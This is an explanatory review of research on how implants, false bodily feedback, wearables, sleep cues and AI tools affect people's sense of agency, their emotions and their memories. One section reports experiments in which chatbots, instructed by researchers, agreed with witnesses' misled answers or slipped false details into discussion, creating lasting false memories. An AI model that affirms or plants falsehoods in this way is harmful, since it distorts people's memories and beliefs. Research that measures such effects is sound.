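*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026), a review, notes that outside feedback can dominate people's judgements of agency when they feel little from their own bodies. A user who can't feel her hand may rely largely on watching it to judge whether she moved it. If software made the right movement at the right moment without decoding her intention, she might well believe she had moved it herself.

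People notice when they lose a lot of control. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026), researchers varied how much control 23 people had over a cursor as they moved it. Participants' sense of agency fell with every reduction in control, and the effect was very large. Changing the cursor's speed made little difference, except that a big slowdown weakened the sense of agency when participants had full control.

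*Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) describes seven people who tried to control a computer by imagining movements while a headset read their brain signals through the scalp. All seven reported only partial or low control, and for three of them the feeling of control depended on the feedback they got. Some gave the computer part of the credit, and one credited "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it". It is hard to tell from such remarks whether the users were detecting the software's contribution or just explaining why the system so often failed to do what they wanted.

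People may not feel in charge of an outcome even when it is the one they wanted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an experiment in which a little help from a computer supported people's sense of agency, while a lot of help reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals.

But in all these experiments the user was trying to do something. She could compare the cursor's path with the path she intended, and notice a difference when the software contributed a lot. Someone whose implant lifts her mood while she is washing up has no intended mood to compare with the result, so she may not notice the software's contribution as cursor users do.

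### Ordinary moods have hidden causes too

Desmurget and colleagues' patients had no reason of their own to move a hand when the current made them want to, yet they described this desire in the same words people use for any other wish. So a person can feel that a state is her own even when it did not arise from her own reasons. This doesn't show how common such states are, and whether an evoked emotion can still be authentic is a separate question.

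One reply is that people often mistake the causes of their ordinary moods. A man who has skipped lunch snaps at his wife and sincerely blames her driving. Nobody would say that the anger isn't his, or that he has lost touch with himself. It therefore seems unfair to treat AK's similar mistake as much more serious.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that electrodes destroy people's reliable knowledge of where their feelings come from, since people may never have had that knowledge. But it does not make the sense of owning a feeling good evidence of where the feeling came from. The hungry man wrongly feels that his anger is a response to the driving, so his case supports the same conclusion as AK's. It is also hard to say which kind of mistake is more common, because researchers can compare real stimulation with sham stimulation, but they can't hide from a man whether he has missed lunch.

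The two cases differ in how the person might find out what caused the feeling. The man can eat a sandwich and see whether the driving still annoys him, and his wife has probably seen this before. The woman with Parkinson's had a much clearer test, because her despair went away when the current was turned off. But the clinicians controlled the switch, and while she was in despair she gave no sign of suspecting that there was anything to test.

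A patient at home could in principle check a log of when her implant had fired to see whether a feeling had followed stimulation. This would help if the implant fired twice a week, but the UCSF patient's device fired so often that almost any feeling she had during the day would have come soon after a burst. She might learn more by comparing her afternoons with her evenings, when the device had usually stopped.

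## Can sounds, vibrations and altered images change emotions without an implant?

In experiments, false heartbeats and small changes to the sound of their own voices have made people feel calmer or more anxious, and made electric shocks hurt more. Most of these effects are modest, and researchers have usually measured them over minutes rather than months.

William James and Carl Lange proposed in the nineteenth century that a pounding heart can cause fear, whereas common sense treats it as a result of fear. Later theories added that people have to interpret what their bodies are doing. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception* that a racing heart can mean anxiety before a speech and attraction in front of someone good-looking. According to self-perception theory, people also learn about their feelings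 from their own behaviour, so a man who hears himself shouting may conclude that he is angrier than he had thought.

A device can therefore change a feeling by giving someone false information about her body or behaviour. Someone who hears a false heartbeat may reason sensibly from bad evidence, whereas AK, the girl who laughed when surgeons stimulated her brain, gave the wrong explanation for a real change in her brain.

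### False heartbeats

In 1966, Stuart Valins showed 60 male students photographs of seminude women while playing them taped sounds. He told some of them that the sounds were their own heartbeats. These men liked the pictures most when the "heartbeat" sped up and least when it stayed steady (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*). Five later studies also found higher ratings when the heartbeat sped up than when it stayed steady.

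The explanation has held up less well. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, suspected that participants were giving the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. They tried 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback, including tourist scenery and reports of eyeblinks. The effect often appeared where people had no good reason to infer attraction from a heartbeat. In the last experiment, it appeared only in people who said they were supposed to rate the feedback pictures higher. Some may have said this because they noticed their own ratings going up, but the result still makes attractiveness ratings poor evidence that feelings changed.

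False heartbeats have also failed to reduce fear. Valins and a colleague had reported that people became less afraid of snakes after hearing false heartbeats that suggested snakes didn't bother them. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial replication that found no significant differences in fear between the groups.

A newer experiment on pain is harder to explain by participants trying to please the experimenter. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played 34 people a heartbeat for a minute before giving them a shock. The same shock felt more intense and more unpleasant after a heartbeat faster than their own than after a slower one. The effect sizes were 0.57 for intensity and 0.48 for unpleasantness, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. The participants'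 real hearts also slowed slightly during the fast heartbeat, as hearts tend to when people expect pain, and people can't easily do that on purpose. The effects were much smaller when a second group heard ordinary tones, which suggests that it mattered that the sound was a heartbeat.

The fast heartbeat made the shock hurt more than an accurate heartbeat did, but the slow one didn't make it hurt noticeably less. This is not very encouraging for anyone who wants to build a calming device.

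### Wristbands that imitate a slow pulse

Costa's team had already built a calming device, EmotionCheck, in 2016. Sun and colleagues summarise a test of it on 67 students expecting to give a presentation. Some felt a vibration of 60 beats a minute that they were told was their heartbeat. Others felt their real heartbeat, the same 60-beat vibration with no explanation, or nothing. The false heartbeat left students less anxious than no vibration (p = 0.014) or their real heartbeat (p = 0.018). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, but the review gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how much calmer the students felt.

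The review also reports no significant difference between the false heartbeat and the same vibration without an explanation. If the explanation adds nothing, the students may have been responding to a slow, steady rhythm rather than to a belief about their hearts. But each group had only about 17 students, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017) reported effect sizes in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*. They gave 52 people five minutes to prepare a speech about animal research and told them that their wristbands measured blood pressure. For 25 of them, chosen at random, the wristband vibrated about 20% slower than their resting heart rate. The researchers switched off the others' wristbands after ten seconds.

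The group whose wristbands vibrated scored 38.1 on a standard anxiety questionnaire afterwards, and the others scored 47.0, an effect size of 0.77. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, was also lower in the group that felt vibrations, with an effect size of 0.54. Average heart rate did not differ. None of the 52 participants suspected what the wristband was for, although the researchers had warned them they might feel it vibrate.

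The 0.77 probably overstates the device's effect slightly. The vibrating group was already about three points calmer at the start, so only about six points of the nine-point gap between the groups arose during the experiment. The difference between the two groups' increases in anxiety only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The authors' affiliations included the company that makes the wristband, called Doppel.

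It isn't clear why the vibration helped. Azevedo and colleagues say their method differed from false feedback because the vibration did not follow the volunteers' heartbeats from moment to moment, and nobody asked them to pay attention to it or control their heart rate. They suggest that people respond to slow rhythms much as they do to slow music. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (2025), Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues take the same result as evidence that people were interpreting a signal about their bodies, because their hearts did not synchronise with the rhythm. That is hard to reconcile with the blood-pressure story, which did not present the vibration as a heartbeat. Distraction could also explain the result, because the comparison group's wristbands did not vibrate while they prepared their speeches. A fast or irregular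 vibration would have made a better comparison.

Patchitt and colleagues tried vibrations so faint that volunteers stopped feeling them once they paid attention to something else. The volunteers rated the emotion in photographs of faces, and on average the vibrations did not change their ratings. In a further analysis, ratings drifted over each 20 seconds of vibration. But some ratings also drifted when the vibration matched the volunteer's own average heart rate, and the volunteers were rating other people's faces, not their own feelings. The study therefore offers little evidence that a barely felt pulse can change someone's mood.

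*Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD* reports a longer trial of Doppel. Participants became less anxious and more focused over eight weeks, but they improved no more when the vibrations followed their heart rate than when the vibrations followed a schedule they chose. The improvement could have come from vibration of any kind, from hope that the device would work, or from time passing. Some people stopped wearing the device because it irritated them or because they forgot to charge it. One person found that it made them anxious when they were on medication, because it felt like a racing heart.

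### Hearing a calmer version of oneself

In their 2018 experiments, Costa and colleagues changed how people heard their own voices. They recruited 27 couples, put the partners in separate rooms, and had them talk over Skype about a neutral topic and one they disagreed on. One partner in each couple heard their own voice through headphones. For some, software made it sound calmer, partly by lowering the pitch about a third of a semitone. The delay was under 20 milliseconds, short enough for people to take the sound as their own voice. The researchers did not tell the couples about the alteration.

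In one study, people who heard themselves sounding calmer felt less anxious during a conflict. In a second study, people who heard their own voices at a lower pitch during heated debates felt more powerful.

An altered voice could also backfire in a way that a vibrating wristband wouldn't. If a woman is shouting at her boyfriend and hears her own voice as calm, he still hears the real one. She might calm down because she sounds calm, or she might keep shouting because she can't hear how she really sounds.

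Software could alter faces on a video call in a similar way. Suppose Anna, the invented patient, video-calls her brother and a program slightly widens his smile. She might warm to him, but she would also overestimate how pleased he was to hear from her. We can't infer much from the voice experiments about how well this would work, because participants heard their own voices, whereas Anna would see someone else's face.

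### Devices that measure an emotion and then choose a cue

The wristbands and the voice software worked the same way regardless of how the person felt. An affective brain–computer interface estimates a person's emotion from brain signals and uses the estimate to choose what to do. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) describes a system by Daly and colleagues that plays music to move listeners from one state to another, such as from neutral to happy or from excited to calm. Another system changes the text of a novel according to the reader's emotions. Both systems are closed loops, like the UCSF implant, but they act through the ears and eyes.

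When Hildt (2021) reviewed home versions in *Affective Brain-Computer Music Interfaces*, none produced research-quality results. One headset that chose Spotify tracks to help people focus seemed to raise their productivity only slightly.

Such a device can respond sensibly only if it measures the emotion correctly. Cameras are an alternative to a headset, but Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, explains why faces are weak evidence of emotion. Early systems learned from still photographs, often of people pretending to have an emotion, and real expressions vary a lot with the situation. Prégent repeats Lisa Feldman Barrett's example of a close-up in which Serena Williams seems to be screaming in terror, although she had just won the 2008 US Open.

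Newer systems combine several signals, such as voice, heart rate and brain activity, which should help them detect emotions. But a racing heart is still ambiguous, both for the system and for the person feeling it.

### Adding a chatbot

Several systems from 2026 connect a wearable sensor to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *EarStreAM* (2026), earphones detect rising stress, a language model generates a guided meditation, and the meditation stops when stress returns to its usual level. This is a complete closed loop, but describing how it works does not show that it makes people calmer. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes a prototype, UbiMyTherapist, that volunteers and therapists rated highly for empathy. Its developers still plan to add a feature that would intervene automatically when a smartwatch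 detects signs of distress.

The best evidence comes from *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh et al., 2026). For four weeks, 60 adults discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day. For half of them, the chatbot could also use smart ring data on their sleep, heart rate and activity. Stress scores fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the ring group started out slightly more stressed, so its scores had more room to fall back towards normal. Mood improved about equally during conversations in both groups. The chatbot ran on a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the data.

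In one conversation, a participant was annoyed about a few unproductive days. The chatbot mentioned signs of stress and poor recovery in the ring data and replied that "it makes sense that your mindset feels more fragile right now". The participant explained that they had spent their energy travelling with a partner. The data were accurate, but the chatbot was still interpreting the participant's body for them, much as Valins did with his tape. People in the ring group used slightly more words about their bodies than the others, though they may partly have been echoing the chatbot.

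Honest feedback could have side effects too. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), several experts wanted a chatbot to explain why it had started a conversation. One suggested it say, "I picked up a bit of stress, maybe your heart rate went up." This is better than leaving the user to guess, but it might make an anxious user more anxious. Parrotta and colleagues' participants felt more pain when they thought their hearts were racing.

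There is also little evidence yet that measuring a person's state makes these devices work better. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a four-week workplace study in which people completed more stress exercises when sensors triggered the prompts than when the prompts came on a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more. The ADHD trial of Doppel had a similar result. It would be worth testing these devices the way the UCSF team is testing its implant, by comparing the closed loop with a timer.

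### How do cues compare with implants?

None of these studies tested a cue against an implant, and their scores can't be compared directly. Azevedo and colleagues' volunteers were nervous for a few minutes about a speech, while the UCSF patient had been severely depressed since childhood.

The strongest emotional effects of electrical stimulation clearly exceed those of wristbands and altered voices, neither of which produced anything like the sudden despair that stimulation caused in the woman with Parkinson's disease. The advantage of implants as a treatment is less clear. In the two sham-controlled trials of DBS for depression, only slightly more patients responded to real stimulation than to sham. None of the cue experiments above tried to treat severe depression, however, so these trial results are not a reason to treat it with a wristband.

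Implants also have better evidence of lasting effects, although it comes mostly from patients who knew they were being treated. The woman treated in Hangzhou stayed fairly stable for more than 40 weeks. The effect of a cue can outlast the cue, at least briefly. In an experiment by Borkovec and colleagues, described by Sun and colleagues, anxious speakers heard false heartbeats during the second of three speeches. The heartbeats made no difference to their anxiety at the time, but in the third speech, those who had heard a slowing or steady heartbeat were less anxious than those who had heard a speeding one. That evidence comes from a single laboratory experiment, and the eight-week Doppel trial did not isolate an effect of the vibration.

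People can take off a wristband in a second or, as Hildt points out, a headset. A clinician can switch off an implant's current almost as fast, and the effect can fade quickly too, as that woman's despair did. But the electrodes stay in the brain unless surgeons remove them, and the patient may need a clinic to change the settings. Switching off either kind of device won't necessarily undo what someone learned or decided while it was on, and some cues, such as those that act on memory, are meant to have lasting effects.

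Although a person can feel a vibration on her wrist and not a weak current in her brain, feeling the vibration may not help her refuse its influence if she doesn't know what it is for. Azevedo and colleagues' volunteers felt the vibration but had no idea that it was meant to calm them. The UCSF patient could not feel her bursts of current, but she knew she had an implant and what it was for. She was in a better position to refuse the influence than they were, even though leaving the experiment would have been far easier than having an implant removed. This comparison doesn't settle whether it matters morally that one device works through the senses and the other doesn't.

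The deception in these experiments also limits how far their results apply to products. Azevedo and colleagues hid the wristband's purpose so that volunteers' expectations would not affect the result. Someone who buys a Doppel knows what it is for and sets the speed herself. This knowledge might make the device work better, because she expects to feel calmer, or worse, because she knows the slow pulse isn't her own.

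## How can devices strengthen, weaken or create memories?

When a woman sees a car crash, her brain first encodes it, turning the sights and sounds into patterns of activity it can store. Consolidation then makes the fragile new memory more stable, partly during sleep, and retrieval brings it back later, perhaps when she smells petrol. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide memory into roughly these stages in *State-dependent memory mechanisms insights from neural circuits and clinical implications*. Sleep may strengthen some memories more than others. *Theta oscillations tag episodic memories for sleep-dependent consolidation* (2026) links a brain rhythm of 3 to 8 cycles per second during learning to the "tagging" of certain memories for consolidation that night.

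Remembering the crash can make the memory fragile again, and it then has to settle a second time, a process called reconsolidation. Some of the evidence comes from rats that have learned to fear a signal. As *Does Recall after Sleep-Dependent Memory Consolidation Reinstate Sensitivity to Retroactive Interference?* explains, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins disrupts this fear, but only if the rats get a reminder before the injection. *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent* reports a similar effect in people who took propranolol after a reminder. Their fear response was still there later the same day and disappeared only after a night's sleep.

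A device could change what the woman remembers about the crash or how the memory feels. She might forget the colour of the car, or remember every detail but no longer panic. Recher and colleagues' headband mainly changed how the memories felt.

### Playing back a pattern from the hippocampus

The most direct attempt to strengthen memories uses the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in making new ones. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes a study in which Robert Hampson and colleagues tested eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. The researchers recorded the activity of individual brain cells as each patient saw a simple image, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out from four or five.

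The researchers then used the trials the patient got right to fit a mathematical model that predicted activity in one part of the hippocampus from activity in the part before it. When the patient did the task again, the researchers stimulated the hippocampus with the pattern the model predicted. Performance rose by 37% over baseline, so someone who normally got 40 trials out of 100 right would get about 55. In a second test, patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and their performance improved by 35%.

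The 2018 model helped the hippocampus encode whatever the patient was looking at. It took no account of what the picture was, as several of the same researchers explain in a later paper. Hampson described the process as "writing in" the brain's code for memory, which wrongly suggests that the device put a picture into someone's head.

In that later paper, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular content. For each of 14 patients, they worked out a separate four-second stimulation pattern for each category of image (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). They delivered the matching pattern while the patient looked at an image, and later tested the patient's memory of it.

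Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, 37.9% of combinations changed, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. With this many combinations tested, a few will seem to change by chance, so the overall two-to-one ratio is only modest evidence. Roeder and colleagues say the patterns were not accurate enough to help consistently.

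Hampson hopes that people with failing memories will one day be able to keep specific memories, such as what their grandchildren look like. But a pattern for "animal" is still much less specific than a pattern for one's own dog. In their August 2026 review of the field, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet established whether the 2018 gains hold for larger groups and other tasks. Dong Song, who worked on both studies, now wants to use AI to study how memories form in real life, according to Ballon's *From Alzheimer's to PTSD* (2026).

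### Stimulating when someone is about to forget

A second method tries to detect moments when the brain is encoding poorly, without acting on the content of the memory. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues tested it on 25 people with epilepsy in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018). The patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic to stop them rehearsing, and then recalled aloud as many of the words as they could.

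For at least three sessions, the researchers only recorded each patient's brain activity. They used the recordings to train a classifier to predict whether that patient would later recall a word. In the next sessions, the system delivered half a second of current whenever the classifier put the chance of recall below 50%. The current went to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, in some patients and elsewhere in others.

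The classifier was not very good: given one word a patient would remember and one she would forget, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But stimulating the lateral temporal cortex raised the probability of recalling a word by 15% in relative terms (p = 0.02). These patients had remembered about 26% of the words in the recording sessions. If the same baseline applied to the stimulated words, the gain would raise recall to about 30%, or roughly half a word more on a 12-word list. Stimulating other areas did not help.

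In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) later analysed 61 sessions with 50 patients. Recall improved by 12.4% when the classifier chose when to stimulate and did not change significantly when the timing was random. So timing seems to matter, which nobody has yet shown for the UCSF depression implant. It is encouraging that the effect appeared again, although many of the researchers also worked on the 2018 study.

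Patients with poor memories seemed to benefit most. Those who normally recalled less than 30% of the words improved by 21.5%, and the others by a statistically insignificant 2.8%. Some of this could be luck, because people with an unusually low score tend to do better next time even without treatment. The sessions with random stimulation didn't show the same pattern, which counts against that explanation, but there were only 22 such sessions.

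The exact position of the electrode also matters. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that stimulation helped only at sites near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains at sites strongly connected to areas people use when learning words.

Penn Today's *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026) reports that Michael Kahana, who worked on both of these word-list studies, is closer than ever to an AI-guided device for memory loss. But the patients so far have had epilepsy, and a device that helps them learn words might not help someone with Alzheimer's disease. Mo and colleagues note that in an earlier trial, DBS of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, failed to meet its main goal in 42 people with mild Alzheimer's.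 That result is a reason for caution, but the trial used a different target, so it is only weak evidence about whether Kahana's method would work.

Strengthening memory may not always require surgery. *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* (Riddle, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis suggesting that magnetic stimulation from outside the head can improve memory for events if it targets areas connected to the hippocampus.

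### Stronger memories without stronger feelings

People usually remember emotional events well, partly because of the amygdala, the brain region whose activity triggered the UCSF patient's implant. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether stimulating the amygdala could strengthen a memory without any emotion. Eight patients looked at pictures of ordinary objects and scenes. After half the pictures, the researchers stimulated the amygdala for one second.

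The next day, the patients were better at recognising the objects that had come before stimulation, but their memory for scenes did not improve. The current came after each picture had disappeared, so it can't have made them look at that picture more carefully. It probably affected the first steps of consolidation.

None of the patients reported an emotion, and in a separate test they could not reliably tell real stimulation from sham. If a device did this at home, its user might remember a stranger's umbrella unusually well without knowing why, and would probably assume that something about the umbrella had caught her eye.

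Stimulation may also help people retrieve old memories. *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the treatment of five people with lasting damage from brain injuries. Implants stimulated their central thalamus, which helps regulate alertness, for 12 hours a day. Before treatment and for several months after it began, the researchers showed them words and asked them to recall events from their own lives.

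All five recalled more events, with an average increase of 45.9%. The researchers also measured how specific the memories were in four of them, and found that a larger share of details was tied to a particular time and place. Four of the five said their memory had improved in daily life. Some of the memories came from periods they had lost to amnesia.

The study had no sham group, and the same treatment had already improved the patients' attention, so they may have been better at searching for memories because they were more alert. It's also hard to know how accurate the memories were, because the researchers counted a memory as successful if the patient pressed a button in time and could later describe a specific event. A vivid but mistaken memory could count as a success. Accuracy matters a great deal to someone trying to fill a gap in her life story.

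A device designed only to improve mood could also affect memory retrieval. Liu and colleagues review evidence that people more easily recall memories that match their current mood. When Anna's implant lifts her mood, she might find it easier to recall childhood holidays with her brother than the argument that ended their friendship, though both memories would be as accurate as before.

### Weakening a memory during sleep

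Zhang and colleagues point out that electrical stimulation of the hippocampus and nearby areas has mostly made memory temporarily worse. But this disruption mainly affects what someone is learning at the time, so it would do little to weaken a woman's memory of the crash she saw last year.

Targeted memory reactivation, which plays a cue linked to a memory during sleep, can act on older memories, but the cue tends to strengthen whatever it reactivates. *No effect of odor-induced memory reactivation during REM sleep* compares three experiments in which people smelled an odour they had learned to associate with the positions of cards. Smelling it while awake made their memories of the cards more vulnerable to interference from new learning. Smelling it in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, made the memories more resistant to interference. The odour made no difference during REM sleep, the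 stage with the most vivid dreams. Playing the sound of screeching brakes to a sleeping crash witness could therefore easily strengthen the memory instead of weakening it.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aversive memories can be weakened during human sleep*, got round this by strengthening a rival memory. Their participants (37 people, according to ScienceAlert) learned to connect each of 48 nonsense words with a different unpleasant image, such as an injury or a dangerous animal. The next evening, they learned to connect half of those words with a pleasant image as well. The researchers then played some of the words while the participants slept. Participants later recalled unpleasant images less well if the matching words had been played, and the pleasant images came to mind more often without deliberate recall.

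This experiment changed what people remembered as well as how they felt. They recalled the unpleasant images less well, but those memories may still have been there. A word might have brought the pleasant image to mind first, and a better reminder could bring back the unpleasant one. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate a novel sleep based technique to weaken negative memories* notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months or years. The images also came from a research database, and the memories were only a day old. Someone's memory of her own accident has had far longer to settle and probably has many more reminders.

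A simpler approach, telling sleepers to forget, has not worked. In *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting*, Schechtman, Lampe and colleagues (2021) taught people to suppress certain words when they saw a hint. During a nap, the researchers played a sound that meant "suppress", followed by the hints. This did not make people forget any more than suppression alone did.

Attempts to reduce fear during sleep have had mixed results. *Sleep for cognitive enhancement* describes a study by Hauner and colleagues in which people learned to expect mild electric shocks with certain faces while smelling an odour. Smelling the odour again during sleep made them less afraid of the faces the next morning, although one might expect it to strengthen the fear. This is possibly because they smelled it repeatedly without a shock, much as in exposure therapy. The stage of sleep could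 matter too. Hutchison, Pezzoli and colleagues (2021) found in *Targeted memory reactivation in REM but not SWS selectively reduces arousal responses* that cues given during REM sleep reduced people's emotional arousal, but cues given during slow-wave sleep did not.

### Sleep cues for post-traumatic stress

In the most realistic test so far, van der Heijden, van der Werf and colleagues' *Targeted memory reactivation to augment treatment in post-traumatic stress disorder* (2024), 33 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) each had one evening session of a therapy called EMDR. Patients in this therapy recall the trauma while doing something distracting, which here included listening to clicks. In theory, the distraction leaves them less able to feel the fear, so they store the memory again in a calmer form.

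That night, 17 of the patients heard the clicks again and 16 heard nothing. A program predicted each patient's slow brain waves and played the clicks as a wave began to rise, about 187 times on average over three hours. None of the patients remembered hearing them. Since the clicks could also strengthen the memory of a bad therapy session, the researchers planned to play them only to patients whose distress had fallen during the session, which was true of all the patients.

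Patients in both groups got better, but those who heard the clicks did not improve any more than the others on the main measures of PTSD symptoms. Both groups also had about the same number of unwanted memories of the trauma. The one clear clinical difference was in avoidance, the tendency to push the memory away. It fell further in patients who had heard the clicks, and the difference was still there a week later. However, those patients had started with more avoidance, so their scores had more room to fall.

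The clicks did make the brain's slow waves larger, and the patients with the strongest response had the greatest relief from their symptoms. This could mean that the clicks were helping, or that patients who were already recovering well responded more strongly to sounds. The clicks caused no extra nightmares and didn't disturb sleep. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest trying them over several nights, or during REM sleep.

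The treatment was meant to help these patients keep the calmer version of the memory they had formed in therapy, not to make them forget what had happened.

### Training a brain pattern without knowing what it is

Decoded neurofeedback also aims to reduce fear without removing memory of the facts, and the person can be awake throughout. Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity that bypasses conscious exposure*. They gave 17 people mild shocks along with two colours until both colours frightened them. The participants then lay in a brain scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, using any mental method they liked. A larger disc earned them more money.

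The size of the disc depended on how closely activity in the participants' visual cortex matched the pattern for one of the two colours. They did not know this, and no colour appeared on the screen. After three days, they sweated less when they saw that colour than when they saw the other. The training had linked the pattern to a reward without showing them the colour.

In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018), Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues tried this with 17 people who were afraid of animals such as snakes and spiders. They estimated each person's brain pattern for an animal from other people's scans, so participants didn't have to see pictures of the animal during training. Afterwards, participants sweated less and had a weaker amygdala response to the animal they trained on, but they did not report being significantly less afraid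 of it.

That last result makes it unclear what the treatment changed. A patient who still feels terrified around spiders has not got what she wanted, even if her palms stay dry. The method also may not act on the old memory, and might just add a new, pleasant association that competes with the fear.

### False memories in mice

Scientists have come closest to directly implanting a memory in experiments on mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez, Liu and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique that makes brain cells respond to light. They genetically altered mice so that hippocampal cells active while a mouse explored one box became sensitive to light. The next day, they shocked the mouse in a different box while shining light into its brain, which reactivated the cells that had been active in the first box.

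When the mice went back to the first box, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to them there. They froze less in a box they had never seen, so they were not simply afraid of everything. The researchers had created a false link between the first box and a shock the mice had received elsewhere.

A mouse cannot say what it remembers, so the freezing might reflect something like a person's false recollection of an event, or only a fear of the box. Researchers have not done the same thing in people. Mo and colleagues say optogenetics is unsuitable for long-term human use, which is one reason memory prostheses use electricity. Their currents affect cells much less selectively than optogenetics does, and even Roeder and colleagues' patterns for whole categories often had no clear effect.

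### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

People can form false memories without any electrode. Psychologists have known for decades that a misleading question can change what a witness remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI makes this worse. They showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions in a survey, and others answered questions from a scripted chatbot or one that ran on a large language model. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked.

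The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as a control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. Participants who talked to it gave misled answers 36.4% of the time. A week later, they had about as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own errors.

The comparison with the survey is the most informative because the survey asked the same misleading questions. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them, so someone who said yes to a detail that wasn't in the video was told she was right. A chatbot that doubted her answer might have had the opposite effect.

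Some of these people may have just gone along with the question without forming a false memory. That's plausible for the first test, since asking where the robbers parked suggests that there was a car. The errors a week later are harder to explain this way, but participants may have remembered their earlier answers better than the video.

The same group got a similar result in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), in which 180 people read an article and some of them then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. Those who used the chatbot formed more false memories than people who read a misleading summary. An independent replication would be more convincing, but two experiments with different material make it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

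Altered pictures can also create false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of photographs. Later, some people saw AI-edited versions, and others saw short AI-generated videos made from the photographs. Videos made from edited photographs had the strongest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false memories as unedited photographs. People were also 1.19 times as confident in those memories. The experiment didn't follow participants for months, so it is unclear how long the false memories would last.

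In all of these experiments, people misremembered details of something they had just seen or read, but nobody came to believe in an entire event that had never happened to them. The details were also about strangers, and people might be harder to mislead about their own wedding. But they are also much more likely to edit photographs of their own wedding, and they may look at the edited versions every year until they have forgotten the originals.

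A wrong detail can also change how a memory feels. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot about the argument with her brother, and it asks how she felt when he laughed at her. He never laughed. If she comes to remember that he did, she may be angrier with him than before, and her anger will seem to her like a reasonable response to what he did.

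## What do people who live with brain stimulation say about themselves?

Experiments mostly show what stimulation does over minutes or days. Researchers have mainly used interviews to learn how people see themselves after months or years with an implant. Many say that DBS brought back an earlier self or left them the same person as before, but a few say they no longer recognise themselves. Nearly all the people interviewed had open-loop stimulation.

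### More myself, or less?

For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes persistent unwanted thoughts and rituals such as washing or counting. The interviews took place between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one said she had become less herself.

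When the interviewer asked patients whether they had changed as a person, some said "totally" and others "not at all", but both groups meant that they could finally act like themselves. One woman, Lea (the names are invented), said that the compulsions used to come first, with Lea somewhere behind them. Now Lea was in front, which she found a little unnerving because she had put Lea away for so long that she wasn't sure who Lea was.

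People who fall ill young have no adult self from before the illness to compare themselves with. Adrian developed OCD at 13 and had lived with it for more than 45 years. After surgery he lost about 95% of his compulsions, became much more outgoing, and switched his musical preference from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He decided that the new behaviour was his own partly because some of it reminded him of his father.

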